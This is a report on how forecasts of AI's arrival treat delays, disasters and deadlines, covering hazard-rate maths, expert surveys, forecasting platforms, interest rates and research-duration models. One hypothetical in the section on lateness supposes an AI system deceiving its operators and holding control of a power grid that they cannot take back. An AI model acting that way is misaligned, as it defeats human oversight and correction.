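# Delay, disaster and deadlines in forecasts of AI development

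## What a forecast of AI's arrival must say about delay and disaster

Forecasts of AI development estimate when, if ever, AI will reach a stated level of ability. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would exist by 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would come between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would come by 2030. The philosopher David Chalmers collected these predictions in *The Singularity* (2010) and added that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

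Most of the argument about when AI will arrive concerns how much computing power it needs and whether anyone has found the right algorithms. But the date also depends on what may delay the research, and on whether a war, a pandemic or some other disaster stops it first. Many forecasters assume these away, often in a brief clause that people leave out when they quote the date. Two forecasters can then appear to disagree about AI when they were only estimating different things.

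### Milestones, dates and medians

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Arrival is the first date on which an AI system meets the forecast's definition of the milestone.

That last clause matters because forecasters define their milestones differently. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system could match the average person and still fall well short of doing nearly all cognitive work, which includes the work of diagnosticians and tax lawyers. So a date for Chalmers's "AI" should be no later than a date for AGI, and may be much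 earlier.

The arrival of transformative AI is even harder to date, since nobody can point to the day on which an industrial revolution happened. Forecasters therefore choose something they can measure instead. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, uses the forecast that real GDP will grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2100. This measure gives a clear yes or no, but growth figures lag behind the technology that causes the growth, and an AI that wrecked the economy before enriching it would never meet the threshold.

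AI's arrival may also have no single date. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to launch AI far beyond human ability, Bostrom (2026) treats the launch as a single event but concedes that the real process may be continuous and spread out. He thinks the structure of his argument survives this simplification. It is a bigger problem for a forecast, because two people watching the same gradual process can date "arrival" several years apart.

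A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over arrival dates rather than a single date, such as a 30% chance that AGI arrives by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 70% by 2080. Newspapers quote the median, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, which here is 2050. The median alone does not show how widely her probabilities are spread or whether she allows for AGI never arriving. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it never arrives, her yearly probabilities add up to 90%, and the median is still the date at which the running total reaches 50%. If she instead put that chance at 60%, the total would never reach 50% and she would have no median date.

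### Hazard rates

Here, a disaster means an event other than AI's arrival, such as a nuclear war or pandemic, that is severe enough to interrupt AI research. The term excludes catastrophes caused by advanced AI itself, which this report calls AI catastrophes. Forecasters usually describe the danger of a disaster by its hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

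Turning a rate into a probability over several years takes one formula. Imagine a large number of possible histories, and let *S* be the share that is still free of the event. In a short interval *dt*, a hazard rate *h* removes *h* × *S* × *dt* of that share. The loss is always a fraction of what remains, so *S* shrinks exponentially, and the probability that the event has happened is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

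where *H* is the hazard added up over time. With a constant rate, *H* is simply the rate times the number of years. A hazard of 1% a year for ten years gives *H* = 0.1 and *P* ≈ 9.5%, slightly under the 10% that plain addition would give. Over a century the gap is large: *H* = 1 and *P* ≈ 63%, where addition would give certainty. The rate need not stay constant. Ten years at 0.5% followed by five tense years at 2% make *H* = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and *P* ≈ 14%.

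A constant rate also implies an average waiting time, which is one divided by the rate. Bostrom applies this to human mortality. Healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries die at a rate of roughly 0.0007 a year, and if that rate held for life, people would live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, years on average. At the same rate, a person would have a 2.8% chance of dying within forty years. So even when the average wait is many centuries, the risk within a few decades can be large enough that most people would want to know about it.

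A forecaster who is unsure of a disaster's yearly hazard needs to convert each possible rate into a probability over the whole period before averaging. Suppose she thinks the hazard is either 0.1% or 2% a year, with even odds, and wants the chance of disaster over fifty years. The low rate gives about 5% and the high rate about 63%, so the chance is their average, 34%. If she averages the rates first, to 1.05%, she gets 41%, which is too high. This mistake is easy to make with expert estimates that differ by a factor of twenty.

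EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* separates hazards by how they depend on time, a distinction it traces to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is danger that accumulates with time spent in a condition. For example, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step hazard is danger that comes with making a transition, such as building a more capable AI, however long it takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) draws state hazard as a slope and step hazard as a spike.

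### Delayed, pre-empted or too late

A conditional forecast gives the probability or date of an event under an assumption, such as that no disaster interrupts science, while an unconditional forecast gives a probability that accounts for every way the event could fail to happen. Some surveys of AI researchers include the assumption of uninterrupted science in the question, so every answer is conditional.

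A forecaster who drops the assumption has to say what an interruption does. "It did not arrive in time" can describe three different histories.

A delay is an interruption after which research resumes, so AGI arrives later. Suppose AGI would have arrived in 2040, but a war in 2032 destroys the factories that make advanced chips. Rebuilding them sets the field back ten years, so AGI arrives in 2050. The interruption moves the forecaster's probability to later years without reducing the probability that AGI eventually arrives.

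Pre-emption is a disaster that comes before arrival and prevents it for good or for the whole period of the forecast. A pandemic in 2035 that permanently ended industrial society would be a clear case. The probability of arrival then moves to "never" rather than to a later year.

Research is late, in the strict sense, when it misses its deadline, the date after which the result no longer serves its purpose. This can happen without any interruption. Suppose a team sets out to build a test that shows whether an AI system is deceiving its operators, and finishes on schedule in 2038. If the operators gave the system control of a power grid in 2034 and cannot now take it back, the test came four years after its deadline. The forecast of when the team would finish may have been perfect, but nobody compared it with the date when the operators would hand over control.

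A yes-or-no question that closes in 2045 resolves "no" in the first two histories, and in the third it may resolve "yes" for a success that came too late to help anyone. The causes call for different evidence. Forecasting delay requires records of how industries recover, forecasting pre-emption requires estimates of the yearly risk of very large disasters, and forecasting lateness requires a forecast of the deadline itself. The causes also call for different responses. Someone worried about delay might stockpile chips, but that would not help the team with the late test.

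Whether a setback delays AI's arrival or pre-empts it depends partly on how far ahead the forecast looks. A thirty-year setback beginning in 2035 pre-empts arrival in a forecast that ends in 2050 but only delays it in one that runs to 2200. A setback can also make research late if it slows the research without moving the deadline. If a war stops work on both a deceptive AI system and a test for deception, the deadline for the test moves too, and the team developing it may have as much working time as before.

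### Chalmers's defeaters

The habit of explicitly setting disasters aside owes much to Chalmers. His argument has three premises, each qualified by "absent defeaters": there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacity to create intelligent systems. He keeps the definition this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, his conclusion would be a tautology. A critic who thinks that humans lack the ability to build AI therefore cannot call that inability a defeater and has to dispute a premise.

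He names disasters, disinclination and active prevention as the main candidates. Disasters, like shortages of resources, are what he calls situational defeaters, in which circumstances are unfavourable. Disinclination and active prevention are motivational defeaters, in which people do not want to build AI or somebody stops them by legal, financial or military means. His examples of disaster include both delay and pre-emption, but he does not distinguish them. He says a nuclear war "might set back our technological capacity enormously", which is a delay, but elsewhere he cannot exclude that global warfare or a nanotechnological accident will stop technological progress entirely before AI is reached. He also includes disasters caused by artificial systems. A forecast of first arrival should treat these separately, because some AI must already exist to cause them.

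An argument on the scale of centuries can treat delay and disaster together with little harm, because AI could still arrive "before long" after a ten-year pause. But the same pause may determine whether AGI arrives by 2045, so anyone who uses the phrase "absent defeaters" in a forecast on that scale assumes away far more than Chalmers did.

He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, and that it is "far from obvious" that there will be any. He doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely, which suggests that he sees it more as a delay than as a permanent stop. When he raised the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. This is only an anecdote, but it gives a reason why one country's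 reluctance may delay AI very little. He gives no probability for nuclear war or any other disaster, and says that considerations internal to AI cannot rule them out.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity may destroy itself by ordinary means, such as disease, environmental destruction or weapons, before any of this happens. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that holds absent defeaters. This reply successfully defends his argument, since Prinz did not dispute any of its premises, but it does not answer the forecasting question.

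In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed things that could slow or hasten progress towards AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. The things that could slow it, which they called speed bumps, were an end to Moore's law (the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), the exhaustion of the easier discoveries, a collapse of society, and disinclination, for which they cited Chalmers. The accelerators were more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, economic incentives, and the advantage of being first. They thought there was a significant probability of AI this century, but conceded that this claim was not scientific.

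Their list corrects a bias in Chalmers's vocabulary, since a forecaster who asks only about defeaters will think only of things that delay AI. But the list is hard to use as a forecast. It includes both a collapse of society, which might end research altogether, and more expensive transistors, which might delay AI by a few years, without giving a probability or a length of time for either.

### One technical view, two published dates

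Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, agree on everything technical. Both think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and a 57% chance by 2053 if nothing interrupts research. Ada publishes this conditional forecast, so her median is 2047.

Ben includes disasters in his forecast. He judges that in 12% of the futures where AGI would otherwise arrive by 2053, a disaster permanently ends the research first. (A risk of 1% a year for thirteen years comes to about 12%.) His chance of arrival by 2053 is therefore 57% × 0.88, or about 50%, so his published median is 2053. A full calculation would track the chances of arrival and disaster year by year, but including disasters would still make his median later. If he also allows for wars and shortages that only delay research, it moves later again.

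Ben is no more sceptical about AI than Ada, although his date is 2053 and hers is 2047. They are answering different questions, so no benchmark result could bring the two dates together, and the average, 2050, answers neither question. Ada's date is better for deciding how fast to train safety researchers in a world that carries on as usual, and Ben's is better for betting on what will actually happen.

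The gap widens when the technical estimate is close to 50%. Chalmers put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". The phrase "absent defeaters" appears in the premise he was explaining but not in that sentence, so a reader could take the estimate as allowing for defeaters or as assuming there are none. Suppose the figure was 55%. If it already allows for defeaters, human-level AI this century is more likely than not. If it assumes there are none, and there is a one-in-eight chance that some defeater keeps human-level AI from arriving before 2100, the unconditional figure is 48%. Ada could then still publish a median date late in this century, but Ben could not publish one before 2100.

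## What surveys and forecasting platforms assume about disasters

Most surveys of AI experts ask them to assume that no disaster interrupts science. Forecasting platforms tend to ask what will actually happen, including any disasters. One group of modellers now forecasts what would happen if nobody even tried to slow AI down.

### Surveys that set disasters aside

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked participants at a conference in Oxford for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Human-level meant that a machine could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity or social skills. Thirty-five people responded, about 41% of those asked, and their median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

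This assumption excludes only global catastrophes that halt progress, so a respondent who expected a regional war to wreck chip production for five years should have included that delay in her dates. The form had no space to say whether she had. Two respondents thought human-level machine intelligence impossible, and three put its eventual probability somewhere between 50% and 90%. These five presumably doubted the technology, since the question had already excluded such catastrophes.

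For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited about 550 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They asked respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to estimate when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, respectively.

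Müller and Bostrom wanted their results to be comparable with earlier polls, and they called the 2011 question "quite similar" to their own. But their assumption ruled out more, because a disruption can be major without being global and can slow science without halting it. A careful respondent in 2012 could arguably ignore the risk of a regional war, which the 2011 question required respondents to consider. Other things equal, the broader assumption should produce earlier dates. The 50% date was ten years earlier in the 2012 survey, but this isn't evidence that the wording had an effect, because the milestone was also easier and the respondents were different people.

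Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year. For the 50% chance, 4.1% did so, and for the 90% chance, 16.5% did. This means that about one respondent in six saw more than a 10% chance that the machine would never exist, even if science went on undisturbed. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their medians. Counting "never" as later than any year would have moved the median for the 90% chance from halfway up the list of named years to about 60% of the way up. The 2075 median therefore excludes some of the strongest doubts about the technology as well as the disasters.

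The same sentence about major negative disruption appears in two questionnaires from AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers: the *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Their milestone is much harder, because it requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the group's 2023 survey, the forecast date for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2047. In its latest survey, that date is 2042.

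AI Impacts also told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do every job counted even if no employer bought it. A narrower task, such as folding laundry or proving publishable theorems, counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year, whether or not any would choose to. These instructions exclude much of what Chalmers called disinclination, as well as the disasters.

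Both questionnaires also include a second question about nearly the same thing, without the assumption about disruption. The question is when "full automation of labor" will be possible, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the date for full automation should be no later than the date for the first question. But in the 2023 survey, the date was 2116 for full automation and 2047 for the first question.

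Those 69 years can't be read as the effect of allowing for disasters, because the two questions differ in too many other ways. Before answering the second, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking through particular jobs may well make automation seem further off. A clean test would give two random groups the same question, one with the assumption and one without it. AI Impacts already divides its respondents at random between two ways of asking for dates (some name the year for a given probability, others the probability for a given year), so this test would be easy to add.

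### Platforms and panels that leave disasters in

Anyone can enter forecasts on the website Metaculus, which combines them into a community estimate. In late July 2026, that estimate was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Forecasters are estimating when somebody will announce such a system, whatever happens in the meantime.

These dates allow for disasters, at least in principle, yet they are still earlier than the surveys' dates, which do not. The different milestones explain some of the gap, and disagreement about the technology probably explains some too. Correcting every published date for its treatment of disasters would still leave a wide spread. The correction matters most when comparing forecasts that are otherwise close, or when using a forecast in a plan.

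The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead reports answers to a two-part question. The institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of prediction. In April and May 2026 it asked them for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the expert panel would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen, assuming it does.

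It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Given agreement, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

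So 2050 is also a conditional date, but it is conditional on AGI arriving. If one person held all the median expert's views, she would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 (a quarter of 80%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore puts their expectation several years too early.

The remaining 20% covers several outcomes. As the institute describes it, the question excludes no disasters, so one of these outcomes is a nuclear war that ended AI research in 2040. Another is that AI never becomes good enough, or becomes good enough but costs eight times as much as human labour. A government might also keep the system off the market, making it commercially unavailable, or the panellists might disagree about whether it had passed the test.

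The headline figure doesn't show how much of the 20% comes from each of these causes, but it limits what the median expert can consistently believe about disasters. If arrival dates are spread around 2050, a 1% annual risk of a disaster that permanently ended research would account for roughly the whole 20%, leaving nothing for the possibility that AI proves too hard or too expensive. So the median expert either thinks the risk is below 1% a year or was thinking about the technology and gave disasters little thought.

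The panel's next survey comes closer to separating them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists gave one probability for a catastrophe from any cause that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and another for a catastrophe of that size caused directly by AI. The difference is roughly the risk of such a catastrophe from other causes. But the number of deaths is an imperfect measure of how much a disaster would interrupt research. A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity without damaging chip factories, while a small war near the factories could destroy them and kill comparatively few people.

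### As fast as is technically feasible

The AI Futures Project publishes a mathematical model of AI progress along with its researchers' own forecasts. Its main milestone, the Automated Coder, comes well before AGI. It is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for this milestone as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030.

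In August the project moved its dates slightly earlier and said that its forecasts would from then on be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". Its researchers admitted that this had previously been unclear. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the researchers had not thought much about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The project's documents therefore gave readers some reason to take its April date of mid-2028 as a forecast of what would really happen, though that reading may have been wrong.

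This condition excludes more than any of the surveys' wordings do. The project gives the example of a government intervening to slow AI down. If a country required six months of safety testing before each new model, few people would call that a major negative disruption of human scientific activity. Someone answering the AI Impacts survey should therefore include the six months in their forecast, while someone forecasting the fastest technically feasible progress should leave them out.

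Readers can easily miss this because the researchers also publish "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which each researcher uses judgement to adjust the model's output for whatever it omits. Lifland makes his dates later because the model may contain mistakes nobody has noticed, and because training data may run short in ways the model does not represent. He has good reason to allow for unnoticed mistakes. The group's previous model gave December 2028 for a similar but slightly stronger milestone, but he published 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

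Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo mostly followed the model and moved his date one month earlier, because events had been moving at about 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025.

These adjustments are all for technical factors, not for a war, a pandemic or a ban. A reader who wants the chance that an Automated Coder will actually exist by 2030 has to adjust further for such events. The institute's 20% chance of no agreed AGI by 2100 includes the possibility of a nuclear war, while Halstead's 20% chance of no Automated Coder by 2035 does not.

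The AI Futures Project defends its choice by arguing that a forecast of feasible speed is more informative than a guess at how likely various slowdowns are. This makes particular sense for a group that also proposes regulation to slow AI down. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI needs to know what happens if she does nothing, and a forecast that included a 40% chance that she acts would partly be a prediction of her own vote.

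### Is the assumption worth making?

Surveys have good reason to ask experts to assume that science will continue undisturbed. An expert on neural networks has no special knowledge of nuclear deterrence. If she is asked for an unconditional date, she has to combine her professional judgement with an amateur's guess about war, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. If she assumes undisturbed science, somebody else can estimate the risk of disaster and combine the figures. The assumption also makes surveys easier to compare over time. When the 50% date in AI Impacts' surveys moves from 2047 to 2042, the respondents have probably changed their minds about AI. Without the assumption, they might only have become less worried about a war over Taiwan.

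This works only if respondents understand the assumption in the same way, and "major" is very open to interpretation. Between the 2016 and 2022 questionnaires, for example, COVID-19 closed universities and laboratories around the world. Most people would call that a major negative disruption of scientific activity, yet AI research continued. If someone in 2016 had been nearly certain that a milestone would arrive by 2021 and it did not, she could have said that the condition had failed and her forecast no longer counted. A critic could have replied that the pandemic hardly affected AI research, and the wording does not settle which of them is right.

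It is also unclear whether a worldwide ban on training large AI models would count as a disruption, since it would interrupt one field and leave the rest of human scientific activity alone. One respondent might exclude a ban as a disruption, while another might include it because science as a whole would continue. If both think a ban fairly likely, their dates could differ by years even if they agree about AI. In 2016, AI Impacts gave most respondents no chance to explain how they had interpreted the question, because it showed the comment box for this to only a random fraction of them.

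Another problem is that fast progress might itself make disruption more likely. Suppose a country would be tempted to attack its rival's data centres if it saw that the rival was about to build AGI. Slow progress would then be more common among futures without a major disruption than among all futures, because some of the fast ones would include a war. A respondent who took the assumption of no disruption literally would therefore give a later date than one who simply ignored war. Few people answering a fifteen-minute questionnaire are likely to have worked through this, and those who did would be answering a different question from the rest.

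A survey could avoid most of this by naming a threshold. It might ask respondents for their forecasts assuming that no event cuts worldwide spending on AI research by more than half for more than two years, and then ask how likely such an event is. Answers to the second question would often be amateur guesses, but they would be separate from the forecasts.

### Why forecasters cannot be rewarded for predicting the end

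Forecasting platforms have another problem that better wording cannot fix. They improve forecasts by scoring them, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. On average, forecasters do best by stating their true beliefs.

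Scoring doesn't reward honest forecasts of a disaster that would leave nobody to do the scoring. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that humanity is extinct by 2050. If humanity survives, she scores 0.09 for saying 30%, but would get a perfect score of 0 for saying 0%. If humanity is extinct, nobody scores her forecast. Saying 0% therefore gets her a better score than saying 30% in every future where forecasts are scored, whatever she believes.

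Scoring also distorts forecasts of AI's arrival, because forecasters receive a score only if no terminal disaster happens first. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 45% chance that AGI arrives by 2050, a 15% chance that a terminal disaster comes first, and a 40% chance of neither. Her honest unconditional forecast is 45%. But in the 85% of futures where she can be scored, the chance of AGI is 45/85, or 53%, so forecasting 53% gives her the best expected score. Even when a platform asks for an unconditional forecast, the users who most want a high score have a reason to answer as if the platform will survive.

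How much this affects Metaculus's dates depends on how likely its users think a terminal disaster is and how much they care about points. It matters only for disasters that destroy the platform or its users. After a ten-year setback, users could still earn points for correct forecasts, but they would have to wait longer for them.

Even without a disaster, few people will put much effort into a forecast that won't be scored until 2050, so researchers who organise forecasts look for questions they can score sooner. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.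 Scores on this question will show which forecasters understand the pace of AI progress, but they are little help in identifying those who understand nuclear war.

Organisers can also pay forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, so the payment comes before any disaster. But this rewards agreement, which means a forecaster who has noticed a danger that everyone else has missed would earn more by keeping quiet.

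### What interest rates can reveal

People who expect the end of the world can act on that belief by borrowing money and spending it, since they will never have to repay it if they are right. If enough people did this, or just stopped saving, interest rates would rise long before anyone knew who was right. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have used this reasoning to ask whether financial markets expect transformative AI.

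The reasoning rests on a standard approximation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *h* + *θg*

Here *ρ* is people's ordinary impatience, *h* is the yearly hazard of a disaster that kills everyone, *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they grow richer. Rapid growth and a higher risk of disaster both raise the rate, because people have little reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years or may not be alive then.

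With an impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, 2% growth and a *θ* of 1, the real rate is 3%. It would rise to 11% if people expected AI to raise growth to 10%, or if growth stayed at 2% but they believed in an 8% yearly hazard of extinction. A high rate therefore does not show whether savers expect faster growth or extinction, or whether the catastrophe they fear is caused by AI or nuclear war. A low rate is more informative, because it suggests that savers expect neither explosive growth nor extinction.

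Long-term rates can also provide information about dates, since the rate on a thirty-year bond is roughly the average of the yearly rates that people expect over its life. If people expected 3% for twenty years and then 11% for ten, a thirty-year bond would pay about 5.7%, while a ten-year bond would still pay 3%.

But disasters that merely delay AI push interest rates down. People who expect a war to leave them poorer have a reason to save, which lowers rates. Uncertainty about future income has the same effect. If investors feared both extinction and a long depression, rates might therefore look unremarkable. Heavy government borrowing can also raise rates, for reasons unrelated to AI.

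Markets are probably also a less reliable guide to extinction than to growth. A trader who correctly foresees an AI boom can bet against long-term bonds and profit when rates rise. If she correctly foresees extinction instead, the same bet makes money only if other people come to share her fear while there is still time to spend it. So a few well-informed investors may be enough to move rates in anticipation of growth, but rates will reflect the risk of extinction only if many ordinary savers believe in it.

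## How long the remaining research may take

Surveys and bond prices give dates without showing how anyone arrived at them. To estimate a date from the research itself, a forecaster needs a model of how long research takes. She might assume a constant chance of success each year, a series of stages, some work that nobody can speed up, or a measured trend that continues to a threshold. None of these models allows for wars, shortages or other outside interruptions.

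### A constant chance of success each year

The simplest model treats research as a lottery with one draw a year. It uses the same mathematics as the hazard rate, with a breakthrough in place of a disaster. Under this model, a project that has failed for ten years is no closer to success than it was at the start.

Famous mathematical conjectures have had a roughly constant chance of being settled each year, however long they had already been open. AI Impacts recorded when mathematicians posed and settled a sample of conjectures from Wikipedia, and found that the share still open fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of around a century. An open conjecture therefore had about a 0.7% chance of being settled in any year, or about 7% in any decade. The sample probably makes mathematics look slower than it is, since a conjecture proved within a month seldom becomes famous. A constant rate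 is also a poor guide once research methods change, and the old rate may already be too low because AI systems have begun to help settle open problems.

Nobody can estimate a rate for AGI in the same way, because it has never arrived. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, published in 2021, start instead from a guess and the record of failure. Davidson assumes that each year of research has the same chance of success but that nobody knows what it is, so every failed year is evidence that the chance is low. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next one is

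1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

where *f* is the chance he would have given the first year. He counts from 1956, when AI became a field, and his central choice for *f* is 1/300. Seventy failed years bring the yearly chance down to 1/370, which gives about a 5% chance of AGI over the next twenty years. Starting from 1/100 would give about 11%.

Davidson also measured research in researchers' working years and in computing power, both of which have grown much faster than the number of calendar years. This made his central estimate, 8% for AGI by 2036, higher than calendar years alone would give. The calendar version gives the same estimate for 2026 whether the best AI can write software or can barely play chess, so it is reasonable only as a starting point, before looking at the technology.

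### Stages in series

Most projects have parts that must come one after another. Suppose AGI needs three more advances in sequence, each taking three years on average with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of two years. The average total is nine years.

The spread of the total duration depends on whether the stages run late together. If their durations are independent, a quick stage often offsets a slow one, and the standard deviation of the total is √(2² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.5 years. If they are fully correlated, it is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 years. Research stages usually share some causes of delay, such as scarce computing power or a shortage of good ideas, so the actual figure should lie between the two.

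The three stages take nine years on average whether or not their durations are correlated, but correlation makes long delays more likely. If the durations follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of overruns, the chance that the stages take more than fifteen years in total is about 6% if they are independent and 13% if they are fully correlated. If the first stage takes six years instead of three, a forecaster should still expect the other two to take six years on average if the stages are independent, but if they are correlated, the other two will probably overrun as well.

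Because of the long tail, the most likely duration for each of these stages is only about 1.7 years, well below the average of three, which a few very slow outcomes pull up. Someone who adds up the most likely durations of the three stages gets a total of about five years. If the stages are independent, the chance of finishing that fast is about one in ten. Scenarios written step by step can contain the same error. By the time the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved to 2028.

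A series of stages also makes success next year far less likely than a constant hazard does. A constant hazard with an average wait of nine years gives about a 10% chance of success in the first year, whereas the chance of completing all three stages in that year is close to zero. But it is hard to know what the stages are. A forecaster may overlook one or include one that is unnecessary. An early stage may also produce tools that shorten the later ones, which is important for AI because AI can do research.

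### Work that extra researchers cannot shorten

Some steps can't begin until others have finished. If a project has *s* years of such serial work and *w* team-years of work that teams can share out, then *n* teams need

*T* = *s* + *w*/*n*

years. With four years of serial work and 36 team-years to share, six teams take ten years and 36 teams take five. A thousand teams still take slightly more than four. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

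AI research involves a lot of serial work, because people must wait for experiments and training runs to finish. If a laboratory spends half its time on human work and half waiting for computers, making its staff 1.7 times as productive speeds up the whole laboratory only 1.26 times. Speeding it up 1.7 times would require staff 5.7 times as productive, and no gain in staff productivity could more than double the pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that making AI progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

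Halstead has tried to allow for serial steps that nobody has thought to model. In his August forecast of how long AI would take to get from automating coding to matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, he gave a 25% chance that such steps would make this take at least six months. The AI Futures Project also changed its model so that a company must train a new AI before it benefits from a software improvement. Both adjustments make the fastest outcomes less likely but hardly affect forecasts measured in decades.

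The model fails when the serial part is not fixed. A laboratory with plentiful AI labour might choose research that needs fewer large experiments, as Lifland expects in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person would also reduce the time spent on serial thinking, though not the length of a training run.

Extra researchers can help even when they can't speed up any single line of work, because they can try several at once. If each approach has an even chance of taking three years or nine, a single team takes six years on average. Four teams on independent approaches have a 15 in 16 chance that at least one finishes in three years, so the average wait falls to about 3.4 years. Adding teams helps less if they all rely on the same mistaken idea.

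### Extrapolating a trend to a threshold

The last model needs no list of remaining discoveries. The forecaster picks a quantity that has been doubling regularly and a value at which the milestone would arrive. The waiting time is then

*T* = *D* × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

where *D* is the doubling time.

METR's time horizon is the most popular such quantity. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. An AI with a 16-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, though the AI itself may take a different amount of time.

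Going from 16 hours to 167, about a month of full-time work, takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months at the recent pace of four months per doubling, or 24 months at the longer-term pace of seven. However, METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this extrapolation starts at the limit of reliable measurement. If an AI's true horizon were 32 hours, it would already be one doubling ahead.

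The calculation also assumes that METR's tasks resemble the work being forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) puts the 50% horizon on coding tasks that are cheap and easy to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. It puts the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies at a half to a third of METR's. At four months per doubling, the first difference equals about 17 months of progress and the second equals four to six. A forecast of when AI will be able to do a company's everyday work should therefore be four to six months later, though AI may already be able to write code that is easy to check.

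Choosing the threshold is even harder. Kokotajlo has asked whether automating a company's coding needs a horizon of one month or 100 years, at 80% reliability. The two are about ten doublings apart, which would take nearly three and a half years at the recent pace.

The trend may not be exponential either. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon will become infinite, which can't happen on an exponential trend. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time, the horizon would become infinite after 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. Going from 16 hours to 167 would take 12 months, only slightly less than the 14 it would take if every doubling took four months, but going from 16 hours to 100 working years would take about 30 months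 instead of 54.

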